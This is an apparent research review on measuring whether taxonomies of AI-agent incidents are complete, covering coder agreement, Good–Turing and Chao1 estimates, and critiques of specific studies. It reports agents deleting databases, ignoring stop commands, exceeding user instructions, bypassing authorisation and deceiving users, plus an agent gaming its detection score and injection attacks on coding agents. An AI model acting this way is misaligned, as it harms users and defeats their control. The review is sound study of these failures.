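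Coders who wrote the scheme are likely to find fewer misfits, because they know what they meant by each definition and can apply rules they never wrote down. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) gives an example from political science, a codebook for statements about European Council summits. Coders who had trained together reached agreement of 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. When people test a scheme they wrote, the result therefore partly reflects unwritten knowledge that other users won't have.

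Seeing earlier labels can have a similar effect. Kumar and colleagues assigned at least one OWASP code to every record they considered in scope, but their reviewer could see the existing labels. They rightly do not call this independent coding or report an agreement statistic. The full coverage they found is therefore weak evidence that OWASP's list is complete.

Using an outside coder is not enough to test completeness. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an engineer who had not seen the author's labels classified 20 incidents and matched all 20 labels, but marked four incidents as ambiguous. The author had picked the sample to cover the classes already represented, so the agreement could show that the definitions were clear but not that the list was complete.

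Coders usually agree more about consequences than about mechanisms. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 of 1,331 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for categories of harm but only moderate for failure modes, so the paper's findings that depend on failure modes are provisional. A likely reason is that news reports usually mention the harm, such as lost money, but may not explain what the agent did. Coders will therefore probably dispute more misfits when testing a list of mechanisms than when testing a list of consequences.

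High overall agreement can also hide disagreement about which incidents fit no category. Suppose two coders label 100 incidents, and one marks four as "no good fit" while the other marks three, with only one incident in common. If they agree on everything else, their raw agreement is 95%, yet the new-category rate could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. Good agreement may also simply mean that a list is coarse. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reviews research in which schemes with few categories generally produced high agreement, while agreement on more complex schemes varied widely.

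### Settling disagreements and logging repairs

After coding, the coders discuss the cases on which they differed, or a third person decides. They should keep the original labels, because agreement nearly always rises after discussion. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), for example, reports agreement of 0.84, measured after the coders had reconciled their differences. *The CASE Framework* follows better practice. It measures agreement before differences are resolved and gives a written reason for every decision, although its first author makes those decisions. Without written reasons, nobody can check whether a "no good fit" label was dropped because of evidence or because one coder gave way.

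When a case does not fit, Tai and Li ask whether the coder misapplied a clear rule, the reference label is wrong, the wording is defective, or the case needs a new criterion that the existing concept does not supply. Only the last is good evidence of a missing category. They revise the wording only if the same problem recurs in most of the cases they review, and they never use held-out results to guide a revision. In a harm test, a report may also contain too little detail to classify, and such reports need a separate label.

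Maintainers then repair the scheme and log their changes. Tai and Li record the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the expected effect. Without a log, later users can't tell whether the scheme stayed stable or its definitions grew.

The log matters most when maintainers prefer merging categories to adding new ones. For example, if an agent spends a user's money without permission and the closest category is "unrequested messages", the maintainers could rename it "unrequested actions" and report no new categories, even though the frozen scheme didn't cover the incident. Testers can prevent this by calculating the rate from the frozen scheme before anyone decides how to change it.

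Adding categories readily has the opposite effect. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extended an existing scheme for the measures that organisations take after AI incidents. Of 23,994 labels, 9,629 (40%) fell into new subcategories. Many of those labels might well have gone into existing subcategories under a stricter rule for adding new ones.

### Language models as coders

Language models can label thousands of incidents and relabel them whenever a scheme changes, but the evidence on their reliability is mixed. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo was 87% accurate at identifying the actions taken to repair harm and 79% accurate at identifying the people involved, measured against 200 human-coded incidents. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used Claude to rate the severity of harms in the AI Incident Database. Spot checks suggested that Claude's rating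 differed from a human's by one or two points on about 20% of incidents. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision, which makes errors easier to trace.

When Lambros and Wilson checked their models' labels, 93% were correct for the best categories but only 13% for the worst, a narrow class of attacks on the stores in which applications keep searchable data. They also had one reviewer label 1,200 incidents before seeing the models' votes. The reviewer's final decision overrode the models' consensus on 553 of them. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that a second reviewer might have disagreed with some of those decisions.

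In a completeness test, a model's most important task is to report when an incident fits no category. The classifier behind Lambros and Wilson's main ranking never did so, although about 38% of the 1,200 incidents belonged in no category. A stronger model identified 49% of these. If a coder notices half of the incidents that fit no category and raises no false alarms, a true new-category rate of 10% would be measured as about 5%.

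Tai and Li found a similar weakness when a Llama model sorted news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve types. The model did worst on "Other", with an F1 of 0.404. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. They explain that coders can overuse or underuse categories defined mainly by exclusion when the conditions for assigning them are not explicit. The instructions for "no good fit" should therefore state when to choose it, for instance when the report contradicts a required element of every definition.

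Models may also rely on a category's name more than on its definition. Tai and Li check for this by replacing names with codes such as L001 and running the model again. In a harm taxonomy, a model could assign incidents to a category with a vivid name like "Rogue Agents" even when the definition excludes them.

Researchers disagree about whether language models are better at applying a fixed codebook or finding new categories. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that they apply a fixed codebook more reliably. In one study it cites, only 31% of the codes that GPT-4 proposed matched human ones, and 42% were unreasonable. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, consider applying a fixed codebook the harder task. In their tests on student dialogues, language models made systematic errors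 and did no better than smaller, older classifiers. Li and colleagues send rare and low-confidence cases to people, which is sensible under either view because incidents that fit no category are usually rare.

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may flag more misfits. Testers can check this by including incidents that people have already judged to fit no category and counting how many the model flags. People should also read a random sample of the incidents the model did not flag, since any gap it missed would be among them.

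### What a test report should state

- The version and date of the scheme, and whether anyone changed it during coding.
- The scope rule, with the number of incidents it excluded and why.
- The source and dates of the cases, and how the testers chose them.
- The rule for merging reports, with the totals before and after.
- Who coded the incidents, whether they helped to write the scheme, and which labels they could see.
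- The rule for partial fits, and the new-category rate calculated both ways, with the counts behind it.
- Agreement before discussion, with a separate figure for "no good fit".
- For a language model, the share of known misfits that it flagged.
- Every misfit, the reason for the final decision, and any repair that followed.

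## How many unseen categories does a test result leave possible?

A completeness test gives a new-category rate, such as 6% when three of 50 held-out incidents fit no category. That figure describes only those 50 incidents, but maintainers usually want to know the rate among future incidents. Statistical methods can set limits on that rate if future incidents resemble the sample.

The rate doesn't determine how many categories are missing. A rate of 6% could come from one missing category that accounts for 6% of all incidents, or from 60 missing categories that each account for one incident in a thousand. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) draws the same distinction for software. Ten defects reachable only through an obscure menu threaten fewer people than one defect on the sign-in screen. Someone who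 labels incidents mostly cares about the rate, while someone who designs a safety test for each kind of failure also needs the number of missing categories.

### What a clean sample rules out

Finding no misfits doesn't show that the rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is p and the incidents are independent of one another. Each incident then fits the scheme with probability 1 − p, and all n of them fit with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

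p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Cases examined, none needing a new category | Highest rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 23 | 12% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Wang and colleagues found that none of 23 extra incidents needed a new category, but that result is still consistent with up to about 12% of incidents needing one. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer and is easier to do in your head.

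With one misfit, testers need 93 cases instead of 59 to get the bound below 5%. With three misfits in 50 cases, the observed rate is 6% but the bound is about 15%.

The same arithmetic shows which categories a sample is likely to miss. In an example from *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, a theme that one person in five would raise has a 95% chance of coming up at least once in 14 interviews. A category that covers 5% of incidents needs 59 cases for the same chance, and one that covers 1% will probably be missing from those 59. Van Rijnsoever's simulations in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (2017) showed that the sample size needed to observe every code depends more on how likely the codes are to appear than on how many there are. A scheme with ten categories could therefore need more cases to complete than one with 40, if some of the ten are very rare.

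### Estimating the unseen from the rare

The upper bound requires held-out incidents, but the Good–Turing estimate can predict the new-category rate from the incidents used to build the scheme. Alan Turing developed it while working on the Enigma code during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for the formula, but Good later forgot the details. The formula itself is short:

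chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ f1 ÷ n

Here f1 is the number of categories with exactly one incident, and n is the total number of incidents. One way to understand f1/n is to leave out each incident in turn and check whether any of the others belongs to the same category. If none does, the incident left out counts as new. This happens for f1 of the n incidents.

Suppose a team has sorted 200 incidents into 20 categories. Four categories contain one incident each, two contain two each, and the other 14 contain the remaining 192. The Good–Turing estimate is 4 ÷ 200, so about 2% of future incidents should need a new category.

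The 2% estimate is rough. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applied these methods to software testing, cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n. For 200 incidents, this means a typical error of up to seven percentage points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a stricter guarantee that holds however the categories are distributed. With 200 cases, it places the estimate only within about 36 percentage points of the true value, at 95% confidence. Narrowing that margin to five points would take more than 10,000 cases.

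Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the estimate is safe for deciding whether to release software because it overstates the risk on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, 50 user encounters gave an average estimate of 8.1%, against a true value of 7.7%. But the estimate was at or above the true value in only 57% of the simulated samples, so a single result can easily be too low. The estimate is also zero whenever no category appears exactly once, even in a small sample.

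The method works only if coders could create categories freely. With a fixed list such as OWASP's, f1 would count only the categories they rarely used.

### How many categories are missing?

The Chao1 formula estimates the number of unseen categories. It also uses f2, the number of categories with exactly two cases:

unseen categories ≥ f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

In the example, this gives 16 ÷ 4, or at least four unseen categories. The scheme would then have at most 83% of the categories (20 of 24), although it should cover about 98% of future incidents.

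The reasoning is easiest to follow when all the rare categories are equally rare. If 11 categories each produce one incident per 200 on average, then in a given 200, by chance, about four would produce none, four would produce one, two would produce two, and one would produce more. The team can observe the four categories that appeared once and the two that appeared twice, and the formula uses those counts to estimate the four that never appeared. In general, if K categories each appear λ times on average, the expected numbers appearing zero, one and two times are Ke^(−λ), Kλe^(−λ) and Kλ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives the first.

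Real categories are not equally rare, and some may be so uncommon that they hardly affect f1 or f2. The true number missing could therefore be far above four, which is why statisticians treat Chao1 as a lower bound. If no category has exactly two cases, the formula becomes f1 × (f1 − 1) ÷ 2, which would give six here.

With so few rare categories, one coding decision can change the result substantially. If a coder decides that the two incidents in one of the pairs are different kinds of failure, f1 rises from four to six and f2 falls from two to one. The Good–Turing estimate rises only from 2% to 3%, but the Chao1 figure rises from four to 18. If the coder instead merges two single-incident categories, the Chao1 figure falls below one. Maintainers should therefore recalculate the Chao1 figure under every defensible coding before they publish it.

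The level of detail has an even larger effect across a whole scheme. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied both formulas to language-model outputs grouped by shared words. With fine groups, nearly every output was its own kind, and the chance that the next one would be a new kind stayed close to 100%. With coarser groups, the same data gave finite totals, from about 191 kinds for one task to about 550 for another.

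### Accumulation curves

An accumulation curve shows the number of categories found against the number of cases examined. It usually rises steeply while coders are finding the common categories, then flattens. The slope at the end represents the number of new categories expected per additional case, which corresponds to the Good–Turing estimate. Chao1 estimates the number of categories at which the curve would finally level off.

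The shape of a single curve depends on the order of the incidents. In the example, the four categories with one incident each might all appear in the first 50 incidents, so the curve could be flat for the last 150. If they all appeared in the last 50, the same collection would seem far from complete. Good–Turing and Chao1 each give the same estimate for both orders because they use only the totals. Ecologists reduce the effect of order on the curve by shuffling the incidents many times and averaging the results.

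The time since the last discovery can be a misleading basis for estimating the chance of another. When Böhme used it this way during a long software test, the estimate sometimes changed by four orders of magnitude within seconds. The Good–Turing estimate on the same data had no such swings. The stopping rule from Guest and colleagues also relies on a recent run of cases, so it has some of the same instability when the run is short.

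Statisticians can also extend the curve beyond the data. In the example, a formula that Böhme uses predicts two or three new categories in the next 200 incidents. Ecologists usually advise against extending the curve past twice the original sample size, though Böhme found only weak support for that limit in software.

### Surveys, software and AI agents

Researchers have used similar models to decide how many people to survey. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* describes a 2017 study by Tran and colleagues, who estimated the total number of themes in a large survey with open-ended questions and then used simulated data to test predictions about saturation. IQVIA's 2025 review of saturation methods classes their approach as statistical modelling, in which researchers estimate the necessary sample before collecting data. *Point of data saturation was assessed using resampling methods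 in a survey* used a simpler method, repeatedly drawing random groups of patients from an existing survey on the burden of medical treatment and recording how likely each additional patient was to raise a new theme. It also reviewed 100 published surveys and found that 85% used convenience samples, meaning whoever was easiest to reach, a weakness that incident archives share.

Software testing is a better check, because a tester can keep testing to see whether a prediction was right. Böhme studied fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs. The "categories" were the paths an input could take through the program's code. After 12 hours on an image-processing library, the tool had found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had occurred once and 70 twice. By the Chao1 estimate, this was 78% of all paths. After 24 hours the figure was 98%, and six more days of testing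 added only about two percentage points.

The 12-hour estimate correctly suggested that testing should continue, but it was too high. It implied a total of about 6,370 paths, but the tool had found only 5,392 after a week. Chao1 is a lower bound on average, so the estimate from any one sample can be too high. For another program, a parser for XML files, the estimated progress was 66% after 100 hours. Böhme kept the test running for 33 days, and the average number of paths rose from about 7,700 to 10,800.

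*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. It addresses a problem that also affects incident tests. A tester who recalculates an ordinary 95% bound after every case and stops as soon as it looks good has many chances to get a good result by luck, so the real error rate exceeds 5%. The paper's method stays valid however often the tester recalculates the bound.

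The test works like a betting game in which a gambler bets that the chance of a session revealing a new kind of failure is below some threshold, say 10%. The gambler wins a little when a session reveals nothing new and loses more when a new kind of failure appears. As long as the true chance is above 10%, the odds are against the gambler, who has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. If the gambler reaches that amount, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance has dropped below 10%.

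Li and colleagues tried the method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model identified and described the failures, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 categories, with fewer than two failed sessions per category on average. After about 3,000 sessions, the bound on the chance that the next session would bring a new kind of failure fell below 10%. But only about 15% of sessions contained any failure, so a 10% chance would mean that about two-thirds of failures were still of unseen kinds. An incident archive contains almost nothing but failures, so its new-category rate isn't comparable with a rate per session.

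They also tested a version in which a language model labels most sessions and the tester checks a random share against the correct labels. This version needed 896 correct labels and about 8,900 sessions, while the original needed 3,045 of each. It suits a developer with plenty of logs, but not an archive with a few hundred incidents.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to situations that appear too rarely in a machine-learning system's data for it to handle them reliably, as well as those that never appear. The same idea could apply to a harm taxonomy, since a category with only one example is already in the taxonomy but its definition has barely been tested.

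### How incident data break the assumptions

All these calculations assume independent cases, but agent incidents tend to come in clusters. One faulty release can harm many users, and one news story can prompt people to report similar events. If 59 clean incidents came from only 20 underlying faults, the effective sample size would be closer to 20, and the upper bound would be about 14% instead of 5%.

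Merging recurrences of one fault suits a test of a frozen scheme, but it would spoil a Good–Turing estimate, which depends on how often each kind of failure recurs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that the formula fails on a curated list with a single entry per bug. Because every bug appears once, the estimated chance that the next bug is new would be 100%, however complete the list was. Maintainers who want the estimate therefore need to keep a separate record of each event.

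The cases should also be a random sample of the population. Kumar and colleagues record how each event in their registry came to light, for example through an attack in real use, a failure without any attacker, a vulnerability disclosure or a research demonstration. Researchers have an incentive to publish demonstrations that differ from earlier ones, which adds categories with a single example and probably raises the estimates. Press reports may lower them if journalists favour familiar stories. Separating the records by how the events came to light shows how the mix has changed, but Kumar and colleagues caution that it doesn't correct for the bias.

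The basic formulas allow one label per case, but many agent incidents need several. Suppose the four single-incident categories in the example all came from one complicated incident. Only one incident in 200 would then contain a category found in no other incident, so the expected rate would be 0.5%, not 2%. Coders can account for this by counting such incidents instead of the categories themselves. Böhme describes a model for estimating the number of categories when a case can belong to several.

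Finally, the population must stay stable, which is the hardest assumption to repair for agents. Li and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the chance of a new failure can change arbitrarily from one case to the next, because past cases would then give no information about future ones. A tester can correct for a known change by reweighting the data. For example, if browser tasks make up 10% of the test sessions but will make up 30% of real use, the tester can give each browser session three times the weight. Reweighting cannot make up for a surface that is absent from the data.

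### When a new surface arrives

In the invented archive below, agents gain a browser, and all six later categories come from browser incidents. The scheme allows one label per incident.

| Incidents | Agents involved | New categories | Total | Good–Turing estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Coding | 7 | 7 | 3 ÷ 20 = 15% |
| 21–40 | Coding | 2 | 9 | 2 ÷ 40 = 5% |
| 41–60 | Coding | 1 | 10 | 1 ÷ 60 = 1.7% |
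| 61–80 | Coding | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 81–100 | Coding | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 101–120 | Ten coding, ten browser | 4 | 14 | 3 ÷ 120 = 2.5% |
| 121–140 | Ten coding, ten browser | 2 | 16 | 2 ÷ 140 = 1.4% |

At incident 100, the last 40 incidents have added no new categories. Good–Turing estimates a new-category rate of zero, and Chao1 estimates that no categories are missing. Even the more cautious upper bound on the rate, based on those 40 incidents, is about 7%. Four of the next 20 incidents (20%) then need new categories. The calculations are correct, but they apply only to coding agents.

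The estimate for the whole archive is still misleading after the browser incidents start. At incident 120 it is 2.5%, because the 110 coding incidents dilute the result. But three of the ten browser incidents are the only examples of their category, which suggests that 30% of new browser incidents will need a new category. In the next batch, two of ten browser incidents need one. Shuffling all 140 incidents would hide the change.

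Böhme saw false plateaus of this kind in real tests. In one run on the image-processing library, the count stayed near 2,000 paths until about hour 65, then jumped to 2,500. Such jumps can happen when the tool generates an input that reaches a new part of the program. Similarly, using agents on a new surface can expose kinds of harm that did not appear in earlier incidents. In the invented archive, maintainers would need 59 browser incidents in a row that fit existing categories to get the bound for browsers below 5%, however many coding incidents they had already classified.

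## What happened when schemes met incidents they were not built on?

Results from published tests vary widely. Wang and colleagues needed no new category for any of the 23 incidents they used to check their finished list, while *When AI Fails, What Works?* put 40% of its labels into new subcategories. Much of the difference comes from where the researchers found their new cases and who decided whether a case fitted.

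### A list built from 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records, 2,249 from the AIAAIC repository and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database. They searched partly by product name, and for this they checked more than 400 names from AIAAIC's records by hand and kept the 98 that met their definition of an agent. After removing duplicates and out-of-scope cases, they had 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

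Two of the researchers read a random 200 of these and described what had broken down between the agent and the people in each. They grouped the descriptions into failure modes within three stages adapted from older guidelines for human–AI interaction. They recoded the 200 incidents after every change, and the definitions settled after more than sixteen rounds. The final scheme has 12 modes, and the 695 incidents have 1,142 labels in total. In the table, "high autonomy" means the agent took the lead while the user only delegated, approved or watched.

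| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the task** | | | |
| Boundary violation | The agent did or reached more than the user had asked | 261 | 91 |
| Unclear provenance | People could not tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
| Unclear agent role | People did not know that they faced an AI, or in what capacity it acted | 88 | 25 |
| Insufficient control | The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
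| Limited visibility | The user could not tell what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |
| **After an error** | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The error was visible, but there was no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tried to stop the agent and failed | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody could undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
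| **Over time** | | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent moved away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| Unhealthy dependency | The user came to rely on the agent too much | 54 | 5 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |

To measure agreement, the two researchers separately coded 139 incidents, a fifth of the total. Agreement ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role. Drift is probably harder to code because it develops over a long period, and a news report may describe only the end of it. The figures are high, and the researchers calculated them before discussing their differences, but both had helped to write the definitions. They also divided the other 556 incidents between them, so only one person coded each of those.

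Wang and colleagues found 23 relevant incidents among 280 records outside their search. All 23 fitted an existing mode, so they concluded that their taxonomy was saturated.

The same sample suggests that the search missed about 228 relevant incidents. The two archives would then contain about 923, of which the search found 695, or 75%. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 82%, or a little higher if some of the missed records describe incidents that were already in the study.

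A search that relies on known product names tends to miss home-made agents and new products, so the 23 incidents were probably a slightly harder test than 23 drawn from the corpus.

### Was the taxonomy saturated?

"Saturated" is a reasonable claim about these two archives in June 2026. Even if 12% of the 228 missed incidents needed a new mode, which is the upper bound from the 23 clean cases, that would be only about 27 incidents, or 3% of all relevant incidents.

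Wang and colleagues could have made a stronger case with data they already had. They settled the definitions on 200 random incidents and then coded the whole corpus, so the remaining 495 incidents could have served as a much larger held-out set. If all 495 had fitted the scheme, the upper bound on the new-category rate would have been about 0.6%. They don't report how many of these incidents were hard to place, or whether any led to another change.

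The evidence is much weaker for agents in general. The 23 incidents came from the same databases and the same snapshot as the other 695, so they reflect the same editors' choices and the same generation of products. The OECD's larger AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor was also available. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in it, about six times as many as in the AI Incident Database at the time. The OECD uses language models to sort its news reports, so a tester would have to screen them first, but could then check whether the 12 modes fit incidents from outside the two archives.

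Overlap between the modes also makes misfits less likely. Wang and colleagues use five deletions to illustrate five different modes:

- Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze (insufficient control).
- A coding agent in the editor Cursor wiped a company's database and backups in nine seconds (no timely intervention).
- Claude Cowork removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop, and the user could not see which files were going (limited visibility).
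- An OpenClaw agent went on deleting emails after its user told it to stop (intervention failure).
- Google's Antigravity agent erased a drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin (no effective repair).

Designers can learn something useful from each label about what the user lacked. But most of these labels would fit more than one of the five deletions, so a coder classifying a sixth would have several labels to choose from.

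The modes for what happens after an error cover almost every case by logic alone. If an agent's error causes harm, usually nobody noticed in time, somebody noticed but had no chance to act, or somebody tried to stop it and failed. Wang and colleagues limit this stage to incidents where the recovery itself went wrong, which should keep coders from using it for everything, but a generous coder could still fit almost any harmful error into it.

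Some modes are also broad. "Unhealthy dependency" includes both a teenager's attachment to a companion chatbot and a Tesla driver who had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was engaged. Wang and colleagues treat these as emotional and cognitive forms of one mode. Another team might have split them into two modes, and the cognitive one might then have appeared mostly at high autonomy. This matters because Wang and colleagues argue that their taxonomy doesn't need replacing as agents do more, since all 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy.

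They concede that this finding partly reflects how they built the list. About two thirds of their incidents involve low autonomy, and a corpus with more autonomous agents might have produced different categories. They also say that a new mode is most likely to be needed when agents act for parties with conflicting interests, which was not the case in any of their incidents. A dispute between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would therefore test the taxonomy better than another case of an agent deleting a database.

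### Harm lists and mechanism lists

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) tested other researchers' lists of harms in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They merged two earlier lists and used the result to code 499 incidents involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They found only one harm that was missing from the literature they had reviewed, and named it "overburdening ecosystems". They also turned privacy violations from a single harm into a category, "Privacy & Security". Their final list has 41 harms in 12 categories.

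Their list of mechanisms changed much more. It started from an earlier taxonomy of engineering failures, but many of the 499 incidents arose from how people had used a system, so Li and colleagues added failure modes for these. They also replaced the broad "implementation failures" with three narrower modes: hallucination, failures of common sense, and failures to comply with the norms of a context.

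The same incidents therefore added one harm to the list of consequences but required a substantial revision of the list of mechanisms. Part of this difference may come from the coding rules. Coders recorded every failure mode that applied but at most the two most severe harms per incident, so a new but minor harm could go unrecorded. The result is still plausible, because a new technology can cause familiar losses in unfamiliar ways, and a list of consequences can include those losses whatever caused them.

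### Workplace agents and generated scenarios

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) applied the list from Li and colleagues to AI agents at work. For each of 2,078 computer-based tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, they asked the language model gpt-4o-mini for up to five ways an agent could cause harm. Their prompt covered technical failures, how workers deal with agents, and wider effects on organisations and society. For example, a quality-control agent might halt production by marking every item as defective to maximise its detection score.

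This produced 8,356 scenarios. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample from their own occupations, giving an average of 4.03 out of 5. La Malfa and colleagues then added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study in which researchers tried to make live agents misbehave.

The model matched each scenario it had written to the closest category in the existing list or marked it as unmatched, and people did the same for the 233 real cases. The researchers then looked for recurring themes among the unmatched cases. Themes that fit under an existing heading became subcategories, and the rest became new top-level categories, which increased the number of top-level categories from 12 to 15.

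In some ways this is a better test than the check on 23 incidents, because La Malfa and colleagues had not written the list they were testing, and workplace agents differ considerably from the chatbots and image generators it was designed for. But the paper doesn't report how many cases were unmatched, so it gives no new-category rate. The growth from 12 to 15 categories doesn't give that rate either, because one new category might hold a thousand scenarios or only one. It also doesn't capture every change to the list. La Malfa and colleagues report that the number of subcategories fell from 48 to 44, so they must have merged or removed some while adding others.

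Another weakness is that a language model helped with the matching. In earlier tests, language models often failed to detect that an incident fitted no category, and here the model was judging scenarios it had written itself. La Malfa and colleagues extended the list to fit the unmatched cases, so their statement that the 15 categories cover all their scenarios follows from the method. Their later trial, in which workers classified held-out cases, is more relevant to completeness.

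One category, "Geopolitical and Security Risks", came only from the 233 real incidents. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios belonged in it. A tester with only those scenarios could have correctly calculated an upper bound of 0.04% on the rate of such cases, but the bound would apply only to what one model writes about individual job tasks.

La Malfa and colleagues similarly attribute the small number of scenarios about harm to society (34 of 8,356) to their prompts, which concerned individual tasks. A different prompt might also have produced geopolitical scenarios. La Malfa and colleagues also ask whether some risks are too novel for a language model to suggest. A second model, acting as a judge, rated the scenarios 1.28 out of 5 for rarity on average, although workers rated them 3.00. Models can easily generate scenarios for hundreds of occupations, but these scenarios are probably better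 for filling known categories than for revealing unknown ones.

### Comparing 15 categories with ten older lists

La Malfa and colleagues also compared their categories with ten existing classifications, including CSET's harm framework, the MIT AI Risk Repository and a taxonomy of risks from multi-agent systems. For each of their 15 categories, they recorded whether each classification had a full match, a partial match or none.

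The ten older lists cover harm to people well but harm to organisations poorly. Nine fully match "Discriminatory Outcomes", seven match "Physical Risks" and six match "Psychological and Social Risks". Eight lists omit "Operational Failures" entirely, seven omit "Strategic Failures" entirely, and none fully matches either. Only two fully match "Erroneous Actions", the largest category in the generated scenarios at 30.6%.

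"Manipulative Behaviour" also has only two full matches, in the multi-agent taxonomy and the MIT repository. La Malfa and colleagues describe both as built specifically for agentic systems, but the MIT repository covers AI risks in general. The distinction between lists for agents and lists for other AI is therefore less clear than they suggest.

This comparison matches categories with categories, so it can't show how many incidents would fit no category in an older list. In one of Wang and colleagues' incidents, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. This clearly fits La Malfa and colleagues' category "Operational Failures". A coder using an older list without that category might still record the outage as a financial loss. The list would then cover the incident, but the record wouldn't show that a service had stopped.

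La Malfa and colleagues also compared the lists in only one direction. They looked for their own 15 categories in the older lists, so their list matches itself perfectly and the comparison misses any category that only the older lists contain. A fair test would also look for each older list's categories among the 15.

### What research papers had missed about coding agents

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, compared failures described in the research literature with failures reported by users. They built a first codebook from 185 papers, with entries such as copyright violation, invented software packages and biased code. They then confirmed 547 safety failures in public GitHub reports for 13 AI coding models and tools.

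The most common failures in these incidents were violated user constraints, destructive operations, bypassed authorisation, and deception. More than 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software. Al Hasan and Biswas describe these patterns as largely missing from earlier literature. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month and duplicated other services without warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30.

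User reports can evidently reveal failures that researchers have neglected. Deception is one example, because only eight of the 8,356 scenarios La Malfa and colleagues' model produced involved manipulative behaviour. Deception and manipulative behaviour may not be equivalent categories, though, since a false claim to have finished a task might count as deception in one scheme and as a defective output in the other.

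Al Hasan and Biswas's study can't give a new-category rate for the original codebook, because the coders added codes as they worked. One coder first coded 118 reports to ground the codebook in real cases, and two more annotators then trained on another 100. In two validation rounds, of 30 and 39 reports, the annotators' agreement with the first coder was 0.93 and 1.00. All three then coded the remaining reports and noted anything new. At the end they merged related codes. For example, infinite loops and memory leaks both went into "Resource Exhaustion". The final taxonomy has 33 types of risk.

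Al Hasan and Biswas call this taxonomy "collectively exhaustive". It may cover the 547 reports they built it from, but they did not test the finished version on new ones. Their selection of reports may also have hidden some gaps. Three language models voted on which of 16,586 reports concerned safety and passed only 789 to human reviewers. A failure that the models did not recognise as a safety problem would not have reached the reviewers.

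*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) groups 199 agent incidents by where they happened and what caused them. The largest class, attacks that plant instructions for coding agents, contains 27 incidents, while 14 classes contain only one. The paper did not test an existing list, but these counts give a rough Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will need a new class, which is 14 ÷ 199, or about 7%.

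This estimate is compatible with Wang and colleagues' zero out of 23. A sample of 23 is too small to rule out 7%, and the classes behind this estimate are also finer than theirs. Each one combines a setting with a cause, so a known cause in a new setting counts as new.

The 7% is also uncertain because the mix of incidents is changing quickly. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Of the 199 incidents, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, and only 72 caused harm in real use, 62 of them without an attacker. A list designed mainly around attacks would fit most of the harm in this collection poorly.

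### When 40% of labels were new

The highest figure comes from a taxonomy of responses rather than harms. *When AI Fails, What Works?* tested MIT's list of measures that organisations can take against AI risks. MIT built the list without using any incidents, by sorting 831 measures from 13 published frameworks into four categories with 23 subcategories. The study used GPT-5-mini to search 9,705 news articles about AI incidents for responses, and it found and classified responses in 6,893 of them.

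The new labels, 40% of the total, fell into nine subcategories. Most of these subcategories belong to four new categories: restrictions on a product or its use, legal and regulatory action, financial and market measures, and denial. The 67% expansion reported in the study is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones (9,629 ÷ 14,365) rather than by the total.

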